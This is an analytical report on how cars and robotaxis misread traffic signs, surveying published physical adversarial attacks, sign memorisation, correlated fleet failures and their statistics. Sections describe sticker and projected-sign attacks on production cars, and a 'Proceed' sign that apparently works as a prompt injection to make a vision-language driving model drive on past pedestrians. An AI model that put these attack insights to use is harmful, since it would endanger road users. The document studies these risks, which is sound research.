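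Crash records do little to improve this estimate. VUFO notes that national accident databases rely on police reports, and that police do not usually reconstruct crashes, so they cannot state how fast the vehicles were going. These reports are also unlikely to include the speed limit the car was displaying. The first explanation for a crash can also be wrong. After a motorway collision killed seven people in Romania in January 2026, suspicion fell on driver assistance, but Brussels Signal reports that the car had not been using lane assistance and that its driver was under the influence of alcohol, cocaine and cannabis.

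Car makers are in a better position to measure harm, but European law has not required them to report the most useful figures. The European Commission's regulation on speed assistance made them report how much people drive with the system switched on, and how often drivers keep to or override the speed limit it determines. It did not make them report how often that limit was wrong, so a driver who overrides an incorrect limit of 30 on a motorway is counted in the same way as one who speeds through a village.

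### Tolerance in ordinary traffic

Some cars already on the road get 10% to 26% of speed limit changes wrong, and the evidence of harm is hundreds of complaints and a smaller number of collisions. This supports Gilmer and colleagues' claim that vehicles have to cope with misread signs, and suggests that most do, at least with a driver on board. It is weaker evidence about driverless taxis, which have different sensors and maps and no driver to correct mistakes.

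The approval test is also designed to sample ordinary driving. The manufacturer, the testing service and the approval authority agree on a route in advance, and under the regulation they are not to choose a route so extreme that it makes a car fail. This is reasonable for comparing products, but a pass is weak evidence of how a car performs in the few places where a wrong limit would be most dangerous.

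Even a perfect count of misreadings and collisions would leave this gap. In the illustration, one misreading in 2 million ends in a collision. Every misreading may carry that same small risk, or one in 20,000 may happen at a dangerous site, where 1% of misreadings end in a collision, while the rest are harmless. Either way, there would be 91 collisions a year. In the first case, an attacker who caused 1,000 extra misreadings would cause 0.0005 collisions on average at any site. In the second, the same attacker would cause an average of ten at a dangerous site, if they could find one.

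## Attack tests on research models and production cars

An attacker who has found a dangerous junction still has to make cars misread the sign there. Researchers have tried this since 2017, first on software that reads photographs and later on production cars. Their success rates range from 0 to 100%, and much of the difference depends on which system they tested.

### From classifiers to detectors

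Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, trained a network to sort pictures of American road signs into 17 types. They had full access to the network and used that access to design altered stop signs. One looked faded, and others appeared to have graffiti or abstract art on them. The network classified the faded sign and the abstract one as speed limit signs at every distance and angle tested. It misclassified the graffiti sign in two thirds of the tests.

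The researchers cropped the sign out of each picture and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels, so the network did not have to find it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran the same photographs and videos through YOLO and Faster R-CNN, two widely used detectors that search the whole scene. Both found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues suggested that this was because a detector draws its own box around a sign and rarely places it exactly, so the pattern reaches the classification step shifted, rescaled and with some background around it. They saw no evidence of a pattern that could survive these changes, but they did not rule one out.

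Two groups produced such patterns in 2018. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) made YOLO miss a stop sign in 63.5% of outdoor video frames by putting stickers on it, and in 72.5% by covering it with a printed poster. The poster also worked as a transfer attack. Faster R-CNN, which the researchers had not used to design the poster, missed the sign in 40.2% of outdoor frames.

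In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) drove towards altered stop signs at 5 to 15 mph while a phone filmed through the windscreen. An ordinary stop sign stood alongside for comparison. Faster R-CNN, a detector whose inner workings the researchers knew, recognised the ordinary sign in every frame. It recognised one altered sign in 1 of 405 frames, and the other two in none of 445 and 367 frames. The researchers also tested other detectors on 15 indoor photographs of each sign, and the results varied widely. The sign designed to resemble a sports ball fooled one of these detectors in all 15 photographs, while two others recognised it as a stop sign in all 15.

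### Early tests on production cars

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests of lane recognition on a Tesla Model S 75 running 2018 software. The team first tried to hide a lane line, but succeeded only with patches that a driver would probably notice. They concluded that the system was hard to fool in this way, and suspected that Tesla had trained the system on many broken and half-covered lines.

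They then tried the reverse, using three small stickers on the road at a junction to make the car detect a line that wasn't there. Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, followed the false line into the oncoming lane. If Tencent's guess about the training is right, the same training that helps the car detect worn lines may also have made it more likely to mistake a few marks for a line. The report does not state how many times the team ran the test or how often it worked.

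In a statement that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. This is the argument from tolerance again, and it depends on the driver reacting before the car has crossed the junction.

The best-known test of sign reading came a year later. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes an attack on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. Researchers at the security company began with four stickers on a 35 mph sign, removed them one by one, and found that a single short strip of black tape was enough to make the car read 85. Many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it.

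When the driver double-tapped a lever to switch on cruise control, the car took the misread 85 as its target speed and accelerated, and the driver braked well before it got there. McAfee found that this seemed to work only when the driver first engaged the system that way. The researchers also briefly tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera, and the tape did not cause a misreading. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, according to Fortune (2020), so the affected cars were already a few years old.

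*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) reports that a Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial driver-assistance device, notified the driver of a traffic sign that was only an image projected from a drone.

These tests proved that attacks could work on particular products, but not how many other products were vulnerable, because each team tested only one or two and had little reason to publish a failed attack.

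### Thirty combinations on four cars

Ningfei Wang, Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues ran a broader test on four car models from 2023 and 2024, which they borrowed or rented. They presented the results at a security conference in 2025 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They name five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but, to protect the manufacturers, do not reveal which four they tested. One car reads only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one reads both, which makes five functions to attack.

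The team chose the three published hiding attacks that had already worked on unfamiliar models in physical tests. These were the 2018 stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, the hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), and a 2022 design by Jia and colleagues. The team made two versions of each, one designed on YOLO and one on Faster R-CNN. The six patterns and five functions gave 30 combinations.

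The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The driver started about 50 metres from a stop sign or a 25 mph sign and approached at 5 mph, the car park's speed limit. The attack succeeded if the car did not display the stop sign before passing it, or the speed limit sign on passing it. The team ran every combination three times.

All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. With the altered signs, the results were:

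| Function | Patterns that worked | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | 6 of 18 |
| Car 2, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Car 3, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Car 4, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. The published rates also did not predict which attack would do best. Jia and colleagues' design failed on every car despite having the highest reported rate, 89.8%, while one version of the 2018 stickers, which had the lowest rate at 18.9%, hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs.

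The attacks are unlikely to have failed because they were poorly reproduced. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild them because none of the three original teams had released its code, but the rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals or better against the models in the original papers. Maps are also unlikely to explain the failures, since no map contains a temporary sign on a car park roof.

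The study is less representative than Wang and colleagues claim. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. To get this figure, they added up all the cars sold by the five possible brands, including many models they did not test and one brand they did not test at all. A brand may use different cameras in different models.

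### What three runs can show

Three failures in three runs are weak evidence about any one combination. If an attack really works with probability p, it fails three times in a row with probability (1 − p)³. The largest p that still gives this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)³ = 0.05

and so p ≈ 0.63. At 95% confidence, then, a pattern that never worked in the test could have a true success rate of up to 63%. By the same reasoning, the two patterns that always worked could have a true rate as low as 37%.

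The runs provide stronger evidence when pooled. If each of the 28 failed combinations worked one time in ten, the chance of 84 failures in a row would be 0.9⁸⁴, or about one in 7,000. Attacks with moderate success rates would also have produced mixed results. A pattern that works 30% of the time would succeed in one or two of three runs nearly two thirds of the time, yet none of the 30 combinations gave a mixed result. Most of the true success rates must therefore have been close to 0 or 100% under the test conditions.

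Those conditions hardly varied, however. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the light within a narrow range. Three runs in similar light, at the same speed and on the same roof, can show that a result is repeatable in bright sun, but not what would happen at dusk or in rain. The researchers explain that testing one car already took over two hours, and that the light would have changed if they had done many more runs.

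They also measured only what the car displayed. A driver of Car 2 who saw the altered stop sign would have stopped anyway.

### A car that remembers signs

While investigating why so many attacks failed, the team discovered that many production cars keep signs in memory after they disappear from view, which the team calls spatial memorisation. They parked each car, held up a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still reported the sign every time, even after a minute, but Car 1 never kept it in memory. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps a lost object for at most three seconds.

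To hide a sign from a car with such a memory, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single correct reading is enough to store it. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. Suppose the car has n independent chances to detect the sign, and the attack succeeds at each chance with probability f. Then

probability of hiding a sign = fⁿ

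probability of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.9 and n = 5, hiding succeeds 59% of the time and appearing over 99.9% of the time. With f = 0.5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and appearing 97%.

Earlier papers usually reported an average over video frames. *Seeing isn't Believing*, for example, reports the share of frames in which the attack fools the detector. Such an average can be badly misleading for a car that remembers the signs it has detected. If a sticker meant to hide a sign never works in the first half of an approach and always works in the second half, it scores 50%, but it never hides the sign from the car, which has already stored it. An attack that creates a false sign in those same frames also scores 50%, but it succeeds on every approach because the car stores the false sign once it is detected.

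Wang and colleagues recalculated the success of the three hiding attacks with this in mind. They measured how often printed versions fooled research models at different distances, and then worked out how often each attack would hide a stop sign for a whole approach:

| Hiding attack | Frames, known model | Whole approach, known model | Frames, six unfamiliar models | Whole approach, six unfamiliar models |
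|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Measuring success over a whole approach instead of per frame raised the rate for false signs as much as it lowered the rate for hidden signs. The appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* succeeded less often per frame than the paper's hiding attack, but over a whole approach its success rate was 87.6% on the known model and 64.2% on unfamiliar ones.

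The figures for whole approaches depend heavily on n, which outsiders can only guess. In the team's model, n is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, divided by the distance it travels while memorising it. The experiment with the parked cars showed only that memorising takes no more than a second, so the team averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. For a car at 30 mph that can detect a sign from 30 metres away, n is about 2.2 if memorising takes a full second, and an attack with f = 0.9 hides the sign 79% of the time. At 0.05 seconds, n is about 45 and the same attack succeeds less than 1% of the time.

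Speed affects the result in the same way. At the 5 mph of the car park tests, a car that needs a second to memorise a sign has about 13 chances instead of 2.2, and the success rate of that attack drops from 79% to 24%. The low speed may therefore have protected the cars, and some patterns that failed in these tests might work on an ordinary road.

Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, though. Car 1 resisted all six patterns without such memory, and the only car that any of them fooled, Car 2, has it. The simplest additional explanation is that patterns designed on YOLO or Faster R-CNN often have no effect on the networks car makers use.

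The two formulas also do not cover cases where the car mistakes one sign for another, as in McAfee's test. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, an attack on a speed limit sign has to work when the car is closest to the sign. Otherwise, it has to work when the car first reads the sign.

### False signs on production cars

The 2025 tests on the car park roof did not include appearing attacks, which the formulas predict are much easier. A later experiment supports that prediction. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, a team that included some of the same researchers developed the logo-like patterns and tried them on production cars from two leading brands. Without access to either car's software, the team succeeded in 97% of attempts to make the cars report two types of sign that were not there.

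This is far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks, but it does not necessarily mean the new patterns are far better. A pattern that works half the time succeeds on 97% of approaches if it gets five independent chances. The new patterns did outperform older ones in tests without a car, where they succeeded 83.3% of the time on average, about five times as often as the appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*.

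In a simulation of a complete driving system, the patterns caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while the older attacks never did. The team measured sign recognition on the production cars and had no comparable result for them. Two brands are also a small sample. A manufacturer could reduce the risk by requiring several consistent readings before the car stores a sign, but the car would then miss more real signs.

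### Natural misses and persistent glare

Sign memory changes the rate of natural errors by the same arithmetic. Suppose that a car has five independent chances to detect an ordinary stop sign, and a 10% probability of missing it each time. It then misses the sign altogether on 0.1⁵ of its approaches, or one in 100,000. But false readings become more common. If the car has a 1% probability of mistaking a sticker on the back of a lorry for a speed limit on each of five independent chances, it reports a false limit on 4.9% of approaches.

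The figure of one in 100,000 is far too optimistic if the misses have a cause that lasts the whole approach, such as low sun. Suppose that glare hides the sign throughout one approach in 100, and that on the other approaches the car misses it on about one chance in 11. The car still misses the sign on one chance in ten on average, but it now overlooks the sign completely on about 1% of approaches, 1,000 times as often as the formula predicts. Nearly all of those approaches are in glare, where more chances would not help because the sign would stay hidden.

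A sticker also stays on the sign for the whole approach. Its effect can change as the car gets closer and the sticker looks larger, but its successes at successive moments are unlikely to be independent. If the sticker thoroughly fools a car's network, fⁿ will underestimate how often it hides the sign.

### Useless on most cars, reliable on one

The car park results suggest, though the study did not test this, that an attack's success may depend mostly on the car model and only slightly on luck during a particular approach. If so, an attack could succeed almost every time on one model even when the average success rate is low. An average of 6.67% could mean that every car misses the altered sign once in 15 approaches, or that one combination in 15 always works and the rest never do. Wang and colleagues observed the second pattern.

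The recalculated figures for research models support the same conclusion. The 2018 stickers hid the sign for a whole approach more often on six unfamiliar models (14.5%) than on the model they were designed for (6.6%), although they fooled the unfamiliar models in fewer frames. If they had fooled all six at the average rate, they would have hidden the sign for a whole approach about 5% of the time. They probably fooled one or two of the six in almost every frame and the others much less often. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' sports-ball sign fooled one unfamiliar detector in every photograph and two others in none.

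The difference matters because an attacker can test a sticker in advance. The 6.67% is the success rate for someone who picks a pattern and a car at random. Someone who rents a car, as the researchers did, and tries all six patterns in a quiet place can find out in an afternoon whether any of them works on it. Such an attacker would have found two patterns that worked on the stop sign function of Car 2 and none that worked on the other four functions.

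On a public road, this attacker still has to wait for a vulnerable car. If Car 2's model makes up 5% of the traffic at a junction, the altered sign doesn't affect the other 95% of cars, and an observer who samples passing vehicles at random will probably conclude that the sticker is harmless. But someone who drives the vulnerable model to work on that road may get no stop sign warning on any trip. The harm across a fleet depends on how many cars share the same software.

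The inference is based on four cars and on attacks that were three to seven years old when the study appeared. It would be wrong if Car 2's results depended on the weather, which nobody checked. But it would explain why researchers keep publishing attacks that work perfectly on one product while broad surveys find attacks rarely work.

### Text that gives the car instructions

Some newer research systems, such as DriveLM, drive with a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs text. DriveLM answers questions about the scene, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead, before deciding what the car should do. Because the model can read, an attacker can try to influence it with words instead of a pattern that means nothing to people.

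In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on several systems. In one scene, pedestrians were crossing in front of the car and somebody held up a sign reading "Go Onward". DriveLM, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, correctly decided to stop. It made the same decision when the sign read "Proceed". When the researchers kept the word "Proceed" but changed the sign's colours, DriveLM decided to drive on.

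The researchers searched systematically for effective wording and appearance, and their signs then succeeded in up to 81.8% of tests on DriveLM and, in the best case, at least 87% of real-world tests on a small robotic vehicle. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and mixed Spanish and English. The attacker in these tests could not see inside the model but could query it beforehand and knew the operator's standing instructions to it, which a car maker might keep secret.

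On average, more than 70% of these attacks transferred to situations or models for which the researchers had not optimised them. The stickers on the car park roof transferred far less often. One plausible reason is that the stickers relied on visual quirks that differ between networks, whereas every model that reads English learns the meaning of a word like "proceed". But the comparison is loose, because the DriveLM figure counts decisions in text, while the sticker attacks succeeded only if a production car missed the sign throughout a real approach.

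*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) goes further with an attack that needs no queries. The attacker places text in the surroundings without access to the model or knowledge of what the user will ask. The tests took place in physical settings and covered vision-language models in general, not cars in particular.

Other recent studies attack driving systems that turn camera images into driving decisions without a separate sign reader. Sun and colleagues diverted a simulated car to another destination on 34 of 39 routes by displaying changing patterns on a vehicle in front of it. In *AD²* (2026), the attacker interferes with the camera's signal rather than the scene. Disturbing only some of the frames made simulated cars drive significantly worse, so these systems did not compensate for the disturbed frames as a car with a sign memory might. Few studies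 of attacks let the simulated car act on its errors, according to the paper.

Systems that read text can also go wrong without an attacker. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a vision-language model on real street scenes with realistic edits, viewed from six cameras around a car. In one scene, the model misinterpreted an advertisement and chose to turn right. In another, it ignored a "Road Closed" sign when instructed to drive forward. An added checking step made the model disregard the advertisement and drive on. Without that step, an ordinary shop advertisement could cause the same wrong turn.

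## Failures shared by vehicles with the same software

A sticker that fools one car should fool every other car with the same software. In the car park tests, each pattern either always worked on a given model or never did. Natural errors can also affect several cars at once, although people who worry about attacks see shared failures as a reason to treat attacks differently.

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix came up behind a tow truck pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. The car hit the pickup after mispredicting how it would move. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), its software made the error because the two joined vehicles faced different directions. Neither car had a passenger,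 nobody was hurt and the damage was minor. Waymo issued a recall covering 444 vehicles in February 2024.

The collisions happened in different places (Gilboy, 2024, *Waymo AVs Recalled After Hitting Same Truck Two Separate Times Within Minutes*), so the location did not cause them. Both cars had the same software flaw and were behind the same unusual vehicle. Most correlated failures need both a shared weakness and a shared trigger.

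### Missed signs and lost connections

A closer natural parallel to an altered sign occurred in 2026. In five events on 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, gives two possible reasons for the May events. The cars may not have recognised the construction zone, or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all of which could drive on freeways without a driver.

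Another recall that spring concerned a wrong decision rather than a perception error. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes only this event, but the recall covered 3,791 vehicles because all of them would have responded the same way.

Some of the best-known stoppages had little to do with perception. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark lights as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes send requests for remote staff to confirm that a crossing is safe, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built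 up. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith had speculated about this cause, among others. He also observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent.

A shared backup that handles single errors well can fail when many errors arrive together, which is a weakness in the argument from tolerance. In an invented example, 20 remote workers serve 1,000 cars and need a minute for each request, so they can answer 1,200 an hour. If each car asks for help once every two hours, the workers receive 500 requests an hour and the cars rarely have to wait. If a power cut makes each car ask after every 24 minutes of driving, the queue grows until about 520 cars are standing still, each for about 26 minutes at a time.

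At least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, according to a traffic officer quoted by Reuters (2026). Police blamed a "system failure". The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with the company's cloud servers, which triggered a rule that made the cars stop where they were, but this explanation remains unconfirmed. Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause by September, when the service had partly resumed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

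On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and several ran out of battery. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) also reports that at least two cars drove over fireworks that people had lit in the road, and one caught fire.

These stoppages show how disruptive a simultaneous failure can be, but they do not show that stickers could cause one. A broken connection can stop cars all over a city, but only cars that pass a sticker can misread it. The events in Phoenix and the Bay Area are better evidence about misread signs and markings, and each involved a handful of cars.

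### Storms, holidays and attackers

Engineers often estimate how safe a fleet is by driving it for many miles and counting failures. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation Paper*, collected common mistakes in arguments that autonomous vehicles are safe. One is to assume that failures in such tests are random and independent.

Koopman and colleagues object, in an excerpt in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019), that software failures are not independent, because every copy of a program has the same defects. The events that expose those defects are not independent either. A blizzard or a wildfire affects all the cars in a region, Halloween fills the streets with pedestrians in unfamiliar costumes, and a leap second reaches every clock at the same moment. They also list coordinated attacks on security vulnerabilities.

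Shared failures also weaken the assumption that engineers can fix a newly exposed defect before it does much damage. A fix that takes two weeks will usually be in time if the defect causes one failure a month, but if a storm exposes the defect in hundreds of cars on one afternoon, most of the damage happens before anybody has started work. Koopman and colleagues compare this to a "zero day attack", in which an attacker exploits a flaw before its maker has a fix.

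Attacks and natural errors can both cause correlated failures in vehicles with the same software, so correlation alone does not distinguish them. Unlike a blizzard, an attack is triggered by someone who can choose when it happens.

### The same average with a longer tail

Suppose that each of N vehicles fails on a given day with probability p, and that the failures of any two have correlation r. If r is 0, any two vehicles fail independently, and if r is 1, either all of them fail or none do. The average number of failures per day is Np for any value of r.

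The variance measures how widely the daily number of failures spreads around that average. Each vehicle adds p(1 − p) to it. There are N(N − 1) ways to pick one vehicle and then another, and each adds r × p(1 − p). The total is

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. For 1,000 vehicles that each fail one day in 1,000, the results are:

| Correlation between two vehicles | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
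|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 31.6 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between cars' failures makes the spread in the daily number of failures ten times as wide as it would be if the cars failed independently. Bad weather could produce such a correlation. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has no failures on 99 days out of 100, and on the hundredth day a storm gives each car a 10% chance of failing. The fleet still averages one failure a day, but all the failures come on stormy days, about 100 at a time.

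Another fleet has the same average and almost the same correlation, with a very different pattern of failures. On most days its cars fail independently, 0.9 of them on average, but once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years, all 1,000 fail together. A regulator cannot determine from r alone whether to prepare for 100 stalled cars several times a year or 1,000 every 27 years, or whether the cause is a storm, a lost connection or an attacker.

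Correlation also limits how much an operator can learn from a large fleet. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 cars provide only as much information per day about the average failure rate as about ten independent cars. Adding more cars barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent cars cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, which is ten in this case. Koopman and colleagues calculate that a vehicle must drive 255 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it has at most one death per 85 million miles, the average for American drivers in 2016. That calculation assumes independent failures, so 255 million miles driven in mild weather without a death would provide less than 95% confidence.

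Popov (2025) makes a related criticism of fleet averages in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*. A fleet that drives mostly in easy conditions can have a low accident rate per mile even if it is dangerous in difficult ones. Popov proposes using data from the whole fleet to estimate the risk in each set of conditions, and then applying those estimates to the conditions in which each car drives.

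In the storm example, the average risk is one in 1,000, but the risk during a storm is one in ten. An operator who knows this can prevent every failure by keeping the cars in the depot on the one day in 100 when there is a storm. Waymo responded to the flood similarly, by barring its cars from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Attacks are harder to avoid this way because they can't be forecast.

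### Why the tail matters

Correlation between failures matters when the hundredth failure in a day does more harm than the first, or when someone must be able to pay for them all at once.

Correlation matters to insurers because they must be able to pay all the claims that arrive at once. Suppose that each failure in the fleet of 1,000 costs $10,000. The average cost is $10,000 a day with or without correlation. If failures are independent, ten or more claims arrive on the same day about once in nine million days. In the storm example, this happens about once in 100 days, and the claims total around $1 million. Insuring more cars of the same kind does not remove this risk. In a fleet of 10,000, the standard deviation of the daily cost falls to about a third of the average if failures are independent, but stays at about ten times the average if the correlation is 0.1.

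Emergency services have a limited number of vehicles and people to send. A city can easily tow one stalled car, but a hundred on its main roads may delay both tow trucks and ambulances. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of stalled robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire. In Wuhan, cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and some passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to Fortune (2026). Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and roads blocked by automated vehicles.

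Regulators may respond to a cluster of failures even if nobody is hurt. Police reported no injuries in Wuhan, although 凤凰网科技 mentions several rear-end collisions. A few weeks later, the Chinese government suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, which stopped companies from adding vehicles or expanding to more cities. In California, regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, suggests that operators still trying to make money may find such failures harder to deal with than isolated accidents.

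An attacker who wants to damage a company may therefore not need to cause a crash. Footage of a few cars driving past the same false sign on the same day could be enough to bring in a regulator.

### How far one sign reaches

An altered sign affects only cars that pass it and run software it can fool. Suppose 1,000 identical robotaxis work in a city and 20 of them pass a certain junction each day. A sticker that always works on a sign there makes those 20 cars misread it and leaves the other 980 unaffected. If each altered sign fools an independent random 2% of the fleet each day, an attacker needs about 35 signs to reach half the fleet in a day. Each additional sign takes work and gives somebody another chance to notice.

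The claim that "every vehicle with the same software will fail in the same way" is therefore true only of vehicles that encounter the trigger. The figure of 1,000 simultaneous failures applies to causes that affect all the cars at once, such as a broken connection or a faulty update. Anyone who deliberately caused such a failure would be attacking a computer network rather than changing the scene in front of a camera.

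A trigger that moves can affect more cars than one that stays in place. Two Waymo cars encountered the same towed pickup in Phoenix within minutes because the tow truck kept driving, and a false sign on the back of a van could affect several cars in the same way. A widely copied image would affect even more. If an advertiser unknowingly printed a harmful pattern on posters throughout a country, cars with the same weakness could misread it in hundreds of places.

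Cars already misread the small speed limit signs on the backs of lorries, with no attacker involved. Because many lorries carry these signs, the error affects more cars than a single sticker placed by an attacker would. Manufacturers can discover it fairly easily, since drivers in many places complain about the same thing. An attacker who repeated an image widely enough to affect an entire fleet would also make the attack easier to discover, because the manufacturer would have many examples to study.

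An attack on one sign therefore causes a small cluster of failures, perhaps comparable to the five events in Phoenix. The harm depends much more on how dangerous the site is than on the size of the fleet.

### Fixing the software

Shared software also allows an operator to repair the whole fleet with one update. Waymo started installing a fix nine days after the collisions with the pickup and finished 32 days after them. It owns all its robotaxis, so it doesn't have to wait for customers to visit a garage. Restrictions can take effect sooner than a fix. Waymo limited where and when its cars could drive on the day of the flood, but it was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall report 16 days later.

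The failures in construction zones were harder to fix. After the events in April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how its cars responded to closures, but seven cars entered a construction zone in May. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software on every driverless car between 16 and 29 June. The update improved how cars recognized construction zones and slowed cars that might be in one. Eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo then recalled 4,488 vehicles and kept them off freeways as an interim remedy.

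Construction zones vary so much that a fix for one may not work in the next, even when nobody is trying to defeat it. Koopman and colleagues describe the same difficulty in testing as the "pesticide paradox." When engineers correct software until it passes a set of tests, they remove only the defects that those tests can find. An attacker can deliberately search for the rest.

Suppose that a fix takes F days after an attack begins, and that the attacker then needs A days to find another pattern that works. If this cycle repeats, the fleet is vulnerable for a share of the time equal to

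F / (F + A)

With F = 32 and A = 7, that share is 82%. If the operator can block each attack within a day, the share falls to about 13%. But an attacker who prepares several patterns in advance can switch to a new one as soon as a fix arrives, so the operator gets no break between attacks until the patterns run out.

The value of A depends on whether the attacker can practise. Someone who owns an ordinary car can test attacks on it in private, but nobody outside Waymo owns one of its cars. To test a sticker against them, an attacker has to place it where they drive, and their cameras may record every attempt. Robotaxis may therefore be harder to attack repeatedly than cars on sale to the public, and their operators can also fix them faster.

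Quick restrictions can help an attacker. If an operator withdraws its cars from a district whenever somebody puts up a false sign there, anyone who wants robotaxis out of the district can put up a sign. Removing the sign is better if the operator can find it. Lost connections need a different remedy. 凤凰网科技 reports that a draft Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires cars to handle a situation themselves when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

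### Running different software

If shared software makes failures spread, an operator could give different cars different software, for example by splitting the fleet of 1,000 into four equal groups. If the correlation stays at 0.1 within each group and failures in different groups are independent, each car in the variance formula shares a weakness with 249 others instead of 999. The standard deviation then falls from 10 to about 5 failures a day, while the average stays at one.

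The benefit of running several programs across a fleet depends on what an attacker wants. Suppose each program has a 10% chance of being vulnerable to a particular sticker, independently of the others. If the whole fleet runs one program, there is a 10% chance that every car is vulnerable. With four programs, that chance drops to one in 10,000, but the chance that at least one group of cars is vulnerable rises to 34%. Using four programs therefore protects against an attacker who wants to stop the entire fleet, but helps one who would be satisfied with any crash and can wait for a car from a vulnerable group.

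The assumption that different programs fail independently is also optimistic. Low sun can blind every camera, whatever its software, and networks trained on similar pictures may have the same gaps. Stickers transferred poorly between the production cars in the car park tests, which suggests that using different software would help against them. It might help much less against written instructions on signs, which often transferred between vision-language models.

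Four programs also need four sets of tests. If each had to complete the 255 million miles in Koopman and colleagues' calculation, the total would exceed a billion miles. An operator with a fixed budget would test each program less thoroughly, so the average failure rate might rise. If it doubled, the fleet would have two failures a day instead of one, which is a large increase to accept in exchange for halving the spread.

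Traffic already has some diversity because manufacturers use different systems, though less than the number of brands suggests if several buy from the same supplier. Within a single fleet, a cheaper precaution is to install each new release on a small share of the cars first. This limits the damage from a defect introduced by the release, but not from a weakness that was already in the old version and remains in the new one.

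## Recorded interference with vehicles and other AI systems

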